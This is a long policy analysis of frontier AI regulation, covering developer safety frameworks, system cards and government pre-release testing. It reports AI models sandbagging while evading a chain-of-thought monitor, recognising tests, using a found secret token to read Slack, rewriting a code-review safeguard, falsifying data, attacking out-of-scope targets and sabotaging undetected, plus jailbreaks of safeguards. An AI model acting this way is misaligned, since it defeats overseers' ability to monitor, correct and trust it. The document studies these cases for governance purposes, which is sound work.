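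A yearly review is probably too slow for the leading companies. The change log in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions in less than five months, from 3.0 in February to 3.4 in July. A compliance team that revises this often should record whether it considers each change material, and why.

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the hacking example, a developer might hide the weaknesses it built into the simulated networks, because attackers could learn from them. It would have a harder time justifying redacting the threshold. The published text must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. The developer must keep the unredacted text for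 five years, which lets an investigator compare it with the public version.

### How the law makes a promise enforceable

SB 53 allows the Attorney General to seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. The state does not have to show that anyone was harmed, although the severity of the violation affects the amount. New York's act has a similar provision.

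Both acts also prohibit all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, but the acts provide no such defence for breaking the framework. If a chief executive sincerely announces that the company ran every required test, but a team had skipped one, the announcement may be lawful, but skipping the test is still a violation.

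Stelling and her co-authors note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. If a company releases a model without a promised safeguard and leaves it on sale for 90 days, a court might count one violation or many. Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53 when a developer breaks its framework, although employees can sue over violations of the act's whistleblower protections. New York's act expressly creates no right for private parties to sue over violations. But both states leave other laws in place, and the attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August cited consumer protection law among the laws the company may have broken.

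A developer can reduce its exposure by promising fewer tests, adding phrases such as "as appropriate", or moving ambitious goals into a separate document that it calls voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says SB 53 sets a very low floor because a company can adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

### The allegation against OpenAI

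The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, five weeks after the act took effect, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the report published with the model that this was its first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The company did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but said it was activating the associated safeguards.

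OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber capability, to protect against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released such a model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the report it had released with the model. It said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

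The dispute depends partly on what the framework meant before the launch. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous and thought OpenAI should have updated it before the release. OpenAI may be right if the clarification only explained an existing rule, but if the clarification added a condition, it looks like a material modification, which OpenAI should have published in the framework with a justification.

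OpenAI and The Midas Project also disagree about whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded that it did, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project answered that the model's less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy is hard to reconcile with its approach to hacking, where it assumed the worst because it could not be sure.

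The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The allegation therefore remains a watchdog's claim that the company disputes, and other developers have gained no official guidance from it on how to read an ambiguous framework.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's policy was once the best-known example of a developer binding itself in advance. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

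Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ greatly for the most advanced systems. For AI that could greatly accelerate AI research, the policy recommends that all developers make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not exploit or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and examine its models systematically for dangerous behaviour. It says it cannot guarantee safety at that level on its own.

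Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies if a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as version 3.1 made clear, but it has not committed to do so.

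The company mainly argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgments.

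Karnofsky's point seems stronger than the collective-action argument, because a rule can't protect anyone if it corrupts the measurements it depends on. The collective-action argument rests on a forecast, since Anthropic acknowledges that a situation in which one developer's pause makes the world less safe "has not yet arisen". It also depends on rivals not slowing down in response to a pause, which nobody has tested.

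Critics reply that a commitment to pause matters only when keeping it requires a sacrifice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Gallagher recalls that the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Another weakness is that if every company measures itself against the others, all of their standards can slip together. Stelling and her co-authors noticed this problem in several frameworks before version 3.0 appeared.

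Anthropic's framework gives the public more information about the risks but less assurance about what Anthropic will do about them. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

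The policy is also separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic announced in December 2025 for SB 53. Anthropic was the first major company to release such a plan, according to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025), which quotes the company as saying that under the law, commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding mitigations attached to them.

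Liability under SB 53 probably does not explain why Anthropic dropped the pause, because the company had already put its legal commitments in another document two months earlier. Liability may well explain why that document is thin. The law still has some bearing on the voluntary policy, because if Anthropic falsely told the public that it was following the policy, it could be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. It is unsettled whether a court would also treat the policy as part of the company's statutory framework.

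### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and her co-authors, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, made the most detailed comparison so far. In December 2025 they scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

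They also calculated that a company that copied the highest-scoring company's practices on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries without waiting for new science. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks.

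These scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The researchers assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgment. SaferAI also helped develop the standard behind the criteria, and companies that prefer another approach to risk could object to being scored against it. The low scores may partly reflect how young the field is, so comparing companies with each other is more informative than looking at how far each falls short of 100%.

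The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and California's requirement that developers comply with their frameworks. The vague language it criticises therefore cannot be mainly a response to liability under that requirement. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher cites, gives no scores, but it found that the effectiveness of frameworks remained uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

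One remedy would be for someone other than the developers to set minimum standards. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the non-profit. She argues that an audit alone would achieve little if the company had written itself an easy framework. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, thinks SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength while the technology is changing so fast. Both positions are compatible with rules about clarity. A legislature could require every threshold to be measurable and to specify which models it covers and a consequence, even if the legislature didn't know the right cyber threshold.

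Some developers have asked for stricter rules. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wanted the law to require more detail about tests and mitigations. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, but in August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it said the act should go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

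## Assessing a model and publishing the results

Before each release, a developer has to apply its safety framework to the model. It chooses which risks to examine, tests the model and its safeguards, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and publishes an account of the work, usually called a system card. One of the most detailed is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical", its highest level, for hacking ability.

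### Choosing risks and running tests

A developer starts an assessment with the risks named in the state laws and the EU Code, and turns each one into scenarios specific enough to test. For hacking, OpenAI considered a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems and a major break-in to international financial systems. It considered people misusing the model and also the model attacking someone without being told to, which identity checks on customers would not prevent.

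Nobody can safely test whether a model would really help a novice make a biological weapon, so developers measure related skills. OpenAI thinks a lack of practical laboratory knowledge is one of the main obstacles for a novice, and it gave Astra four tests of that knowledge. One has 60 multiple-choice questions on matters that scientists usually learn by doing. Its warning threshold is 80%, the consensus score of human experts. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, a score of 63%, but it refused to answer or only partly answered another 16. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. This probably overstates the model's knowledge, but counting them as wrong would have treated unwillingness to answer as ignorance. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as "High" risk in biology as a precaution.

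Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI suspected that many of the answers were in Astra's training data, so it built a new set from flaws disclosed after that data ended. Astra succeeded on 31.5% of those. The two scoring methods may differ, but the gap suggests that a public benchmark can measure a model's memory as much as its skill.

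OpenAI's experts also gave Astra real targets, supervising it for safety but not suggesting any ideas. After 29 hours, it broke into a browser build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. After 12 more hours, it had adapted the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI still rated the model Critical, which was sensible because Irregular's results did not invalidate what OpenAI's experts had already demonstrated.

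In separate tests of the safeguards, four private firms searched for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. OpenAI showed them which layer of protection had blocked each attempt, so they could look for weak points more systematically than an ordinary user could. The firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that the protected model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. The model answered the other 17.1% of the requests it should have refused, although such answers vary a lot in how dangerous they are.

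### Deciding whether to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives an internal report on safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI gives the public a summary because the full report contains details that would help attackers.

The hardest question about Astra concerned monitoring. Before it answers, the model writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought, which OpenAI's automated monitors check for signs of misbehaviour. Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes there. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's.

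OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. This argument is weakened by the fact that part of the evidence comes from a simulation in which OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, which Astra had become better at controlling. Other tests, which looked at the model's actions, also favoured Astra, so the conclusion may well be right. OpenAI adds that it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well behaved. It does not state the limit, so outsiders could not tell whether a later model exceeded it.

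The EU Code, unlike California law, requires a developer to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A signatory's Model Report has to justify the decision to go ahead and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For Astra, those conditions would presumably include a further decline in monitoring.

### The documents and when they are due

A developer that sells the same model in California and Europe has to prepare several overlapping documents. New York's duties resemble California's.

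| Document | Main contents | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report, from every frontier developer | Website, contact channel, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Enhanced transparency report, from large frontier developers | All of the above, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework | The same | The public |
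| Internal-use summary, from large frontier developers | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES, in confidence; DIGIT from 2027 |
| EU Model Report, from Code signatories with systemic-risk models | Description of the model, tests, safeguards, outside evaluations and reasons for accepting the risk | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with later updates | The AI Office; a public summary where needed to address the risk |
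| EU technical documentation, from providers of general-purpose models | Design, training process, data, computing, energy use and test results | Ready when the model goes on the market, then kept current | The AI Office and national authorities on request; a version for companies that build on the model |
| EU summary of training content, from providers of general-purpose models | Main sources of training data, on the Commission's template | When the model goes on the market | The public |

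In California, sharing a model with an outside group mainly for evaluation does not trigger the transparency report, because it does not count as deployment under the act. In the EU, a signatory must update the Model Report when it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk has materially weakened. It must normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

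A single system card can cover much of the required documentation. SB 53 expressly allows a transparency report to be part of a larger document, such as a system card (see the copy of the act at AGORA). The test results in the card can also go into the Model Report and the technical documentation. The card cannot replace the Model Report, which needs details that would be dangerous to publish, or the training summary, which has its own template. It is probably easiest to write the confidential report first and prepare the public card from it, so that both use the same figures.

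Developers can find it hard to keep their published figures consistent. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces extremely difficult hacking exercises and can cheat by attacking an easier target outside the assigned task. The system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked this target in 55.4% of cases, and an appendix added on 22 September reports attempts in 59.6% of cases in an updated version of the test. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what seems to be the same test. All three sources report zero for Astra. Different versions of the test may explain the gap, but a company that faces penalties for misleading statements should be able to say which result each figure comes from.

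Short summaries can also omit important qualifications. The card warns that Astra's ability to recognise tests limits what its good results show. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a brief public version, repeats the good results without that warning.

### Checking the Astra card against California's list

The card is far longer than the law requires, but it covers the items on the legal list unevenly.

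| What SB 53 requires | What the Astra card contains |
|---|---|
| Developer's website | OpenAI published the card on its own site |
| A way for people to contact the developer | None apparent in the text |
| Release date | 3 September 2026 |
| Supported languages | No list apparent |
| Types of output | No list apparent, though the tests cover text and actions through tools |
| Intended uses | No single statement; sections cover coding, office work, health and defensive security |
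| Restrictions on use | Bans on malicious use, and special access for vetted security and biology users |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Detailed sections on biology, hacking and AI self-improvement |
| Results of the assessments | Scores, thresholds and ratings |
| Extent of outside evaluation | Named evaluators including SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo Research, plus four unnamed firms |
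| Other steps under the framework | Internal safeguards, monitoring and review by the Safety Advisory Group |

OpenAI covers the difficult items in depth but seems to skip some of the easiest, including the languages and contact details. This does not prove a violation, because the company may publish them elsewhere on its website. A one-page cover sheet with the seven basic items would remove the doubt.

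The card also omits details that the law does not require but that would help a careful reader judge the results. It does not report whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed with the release. It gives the length of Apollo's test period, three days, but not of most others. The length matters because an evaluator may miss in three days what it would find in three months.

OpenAI has publicly updated the card since releasing it. The change log shows that it corrected health scores affected by a faulty test set-up and rewrote the section on how the model reasons about being graded. It added two smaller models on 22 September and "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, on 29 September. Under SB 53, each large developer explains in its own framework when a changed model needs a new report, and it is unclear whether a new product built on the same model would count as a changed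 model. OpenAI avoided the question by publishing its tests of dots on the day the agents launched.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its employees use, however capable the model is. The internal-use summaries are meant to cover such models. Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from California's public records law.

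Internal use is a bigger concern now that models write code, run experiments and hold credentials to company systems than when they only answered questions. OpenAI tested what Astra might do internally by replaying 54,218 tasks that employees had given to coding agents, with another model imitating the company's tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret access token and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra rewrote a safeguard that stopped unreviewed code from going live.

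A rate of 34 in 54,218 is about 0.06%, so a company that gave its agents a million similar tasks could expect about 630 such incidents. None of the flagged cases was part of a wider harmful plan, and most would probably do little damage. But the same behavior could be far more serious in an agent with access to model weights or the monitoring system.

Another concern is that models that help with research could speed up the development of more dangerous models before anyone outside the company has examined them. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, which OpenAI considers below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

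OpenAI tightened its internal rules after the Hugging Face attack. It encrypted stored copies of Astra, monitored every use of the model with tools, and began alerting staff who can stop a task. A new model must now pass alignment tests, which check whether it respects its limits, before employees can use it widely. The company paused work that did not yet meet these rules. A useful summary for Cal OES would cover measures like these, but SB 53 does not specify what the summary must contain.

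The quarterly schedule is also slow. Some time after the July attack, OpenAI realised that Astra might be Critical, and it released the model on 3 September. A developer could discover a new level of danger, change its safeguards and release the model between quarterly summaries. The act allows a different reasonable schedule, so a developer could promise an extra summary whenever an internal model reaches a new risk level.

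### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor. In internal tests the model had sometimes done things its task did not permit. No state or EU rule required OpenAI to get permission for the release, so the company's own assessment appears to have changed its decision.

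Outsiders cannot tell how strict the assessment was. OpenAI released the original Astra, which also had problems with scope. In a UK AISI simulation, that model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they told it more clearly not to. GPT-6.1 may have behaved much worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standard while state attorneys general were questioning it about Hugging Face. A published limit on scope violations would have let outsiders tell which explanation is right.

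California does not require OpenAI to publish a transparency report on a model it does not deploy, so the state's public reporting system covers only the models that companies judged safe enough to release. Information about the models they held back may be more useful to other developers and to regulators. If OpenAI continues to use GPT-6.1 internally and assesses the catastrophic risk, Cal OES should receive a summary, but the public will not see it.

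### Can tests support the claims that regulators want?

Most of the evidence in a system card is behavioural, meaning that testers give the model tasks and record what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly want assurance of things such tests cannot establish, for example that a model has no hidden objectives. A working exploit proves that a model can write one, but test results cannot prove in the same way that a model lacks a bad tendency, because a model that hides the tendency during tests leaves the same record as one that never had it.

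A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the model recognises the test. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would give itself away in 30% of tests. A model without one always passes. After ten independent passes, the chance of a hidden objective is

(0.1 × 0.7^10) / (0.1 × 0.7^10 + 0.9) ≈ 0.3%.

If the model recognises every test and behaves well, 0.7 becomes 1 and the chance stays at 10%, no matter how many tests it passes.

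Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, given Astra's high awareness of being tested and the short test period.

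The same doubt applies to some capability ratings. OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology because it missed the threshold on all four relevant tests. That rating assumes that Astra performed as well as it could. OpenAI used versions of Astra trained not to refuse, which addresses open refusals but not deliberate underperformance. After its experiments with instructed underperformance, the company wrote that it probably could not detect such behaviour reliably. It had no evidence that Astra had underperformed deliberately in the biology tests, and Astra's strong hacking results make it less likely that the model generally hides its abilities.

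SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, which is the best reply to Seth and Sankarapu. A large developer must summarise its assessments and their results, but the act does not require it to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. An analysis for a California Assembly committee described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A developer can comply by reporting what it tested, what it found and how far the tests can be trusted. The act also bans misleading statements, which favours modest wording, because "we found no hidden objectives in these tests" is much easier to defend than "this model has no hidden objectives".

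This reply works well for California but less well for the EU Code, which requires a signatory to conclude that the risk of losing control of its model is acceptable. Seth and Sankarapu also distinguish what satisfies a law from what an outsider can verify, and their argument is about verification. Their survey of 21 laws and policies is weaker support, because they checked only four against the original legal text and they list civil penalties among the things California dropped when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. SB 53 also has civil penalties.

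Another reply is that a developer does not need to know a model's goals if it can limit the damage the model could do. This approach, called AI control, relies on isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop a task. The Astra results partly support it. In the hacking test, a monitor that saw both the model's reasoning and its actions caught every attack on the forbidden target, even when OpenAI had told Astra to hide. In a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems, however, Astra sometimes carried out sabotage without triggering the alert that summons the security team. Control therefore seems more dependable against conspicuous attacks than against quiet sabotage or deliberate underperformance.

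Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, if one answer in a thousand were deceptive, about ten of every eleven flagged answers would be honest. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which an outside verifier repeats the developer's probe results and two related tests on secure hardware, without taking possession of the model, and publishes the outcome whatever it is. They think the simpler parts could work now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of tests is not yet feasible on the largest models.

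They acknowledge that this might replace one kind of weak evidence with another, since a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims. Regulators could start on that now by requiring a margin of error with every result of zero failures. OpenAI reports no misaligned behaviour by dots in 151 tasks that contained misleading hints. Even if those tasks were independent and typical of real use, and the model did not recognise the test, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2% at 95% confidence.

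## Giving government testers access before release

Government testers can check some things a developer cannot check alone. They may know classified facts about weapons or foreign hacking operations, and they have no product to sell. In the United States and Britain, they see a model before release only if its developer agrees. In June 2026, the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though both companies were already working with its testers.

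### How a test runs

Testing before release starts with an agreement between the developer and the testing body. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also cover testing after release and joint research.

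The developer then decides which version to share. CAISI often receives models with their safeguards reduced or removed, for the same reason that developers switch them off in their own capability tests. Testers also need the version that customers will use, to find out how hard its safeguards are to defeat. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

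Testing an early version of a model leaves the developer time to act on the findings, but later training may make them out of date. Testing a nearly finished version gives more accurate results, but by then the company has a launch date and may resist delay. US officials have asked for models as close to release as possible.

A developer can protect a model's weights by keeping them on its own servers and letting testers connect remotely, but the company might then be able to read the testers' questions, which is a problem for secret work. CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified environments. If the developer has to install a copy of the model there, the weights can be stolen from one more place, so both sides need to limit who can use the model and log every use.

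Testers also have to contain the models they test. In July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's hacking tests, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours and began building new network controls and live monitoring.

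Officials from several agencies may take part in CAISI's tests. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The public learns much less than these officials do. UK AISI publishes some of its findings, but it was Anthropic, for example, that disclosed CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards. Developers can use the findings to fix weaknesses, but neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a release.

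Before it grants access, a developer should settle in writing:

- the exact model versions, and which safeguards it will switch off;
- where the model will run, who can use it and whether it can reach the internet;
- who can stop a test, and whom they must call;
- the dates, and what happens if the model changes in the meantime;
- who sees the findings, and what each side may publish.

The last item affects compliance with SB 53's rules on outside evaluators and misleading statements. A developer that implied CAISI had approved its model would risk breaking the rule on misleading statements, because CAISI has no power to approve models.

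### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed national security officials, and that the White House began to consider compulsory reviews. President Trump chose a voluntary system instead. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set it up.

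The order told them to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can ask during development whether a model qualifies. Agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a company may find it harder to predict whether its model is covered than under a computing threshold, which it can check for itself.

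A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together, though press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. If those partners then get two weeks of access before the public does, the public could wait 44 days from the start of government access. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted 14.

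The order also bars anyone from reading its section on frontier models as authority to create a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This protection is limited, because another clause expressly preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers.

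### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August, but the White House did not plan to publish it.

Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. Nolan adds Google and reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, names the same six large companies as participants. None of these accounts mentions xAI, which has an agreement with CAISI, but none gives a complete list.

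Outsiders know the framework's contents only from unnamed people. According to their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. They also say that a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, reviews each model, and that the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

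Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff, though the phrase might also refer to government employees. If she is right, the framework would restrict internal use, which release rules usually don't cover, and a company could lose the use of its best model for up to a month.

The government has a plausible reason to keep the hacking benchmark secret, because a developer that had seen the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not justify keeping deadlines, responsibilities or the appeals process secret. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a group of senators asked the administration how it would classify models as national security risks, which agencies would decide, whether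 independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the secrecy "baffling".

The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Officials had little reason to expect Chinese developers to volunteer theirs for testing. But testing before release is arguably more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. The exclusion might also hurt the American companies that make these models, some of which told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

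### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The strongest test of whether cooperation was voluntary came on Friday 12 June, ten days after the order. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off all foreign nationals from both versions, including those who worked for the company or lived in the United States. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

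The directive was based on export controls, not on the June order. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued it. The firm describes the directive as the first known use of export control powers of this kind. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including competitors' models, and found they could do the same security work. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the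 controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By Anthropic's dates the controls lasted 18 days, which Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) rounds to two weeks.

Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to present the finding as minor. An administration official gave Axios a more serious account, according to 9to5Mac. The official said that another company's claim that it could jailbreak Mythos had alarmed officials about national security, and that the administration had tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model. If so, the government asked Anthropic to hold back before using a power that the company could not refuse.

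Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so by this account the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly. The department may have had other evidence, or it may have acted before CAISI reached that view. Anthropic received the order suddenly, despite months of cooperation.

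The dispute also showed that there was no agreement on how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to score jailbreaks on how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help, how little effort they need and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. A government would want to score jailbreaks itself, because the developer has an interest in the result.

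Anthropic complied but objected to the process. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also promised to give officials more early access to models and safeguards, assign staff to work beside the testers, provide computing power for the testers' research and report significant jailbreaks quickly.

Other developers can prepare for a similar order by making sure they can restrict a model by customer and verify where their users are from. They may then be able to keep serving some of those users.

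### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 Sol and its release plans in June. The government asked OpenAI to start with a small group of trusted partners but did not order it to, and OpenAI wrote that it was doing so because of the request.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. TNW (2026), a technology news site, cited a Bloomberg report that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. If officials could reject a customer, the preview worked much like a temporary licence; otherwise, OpenAI decided who got access.

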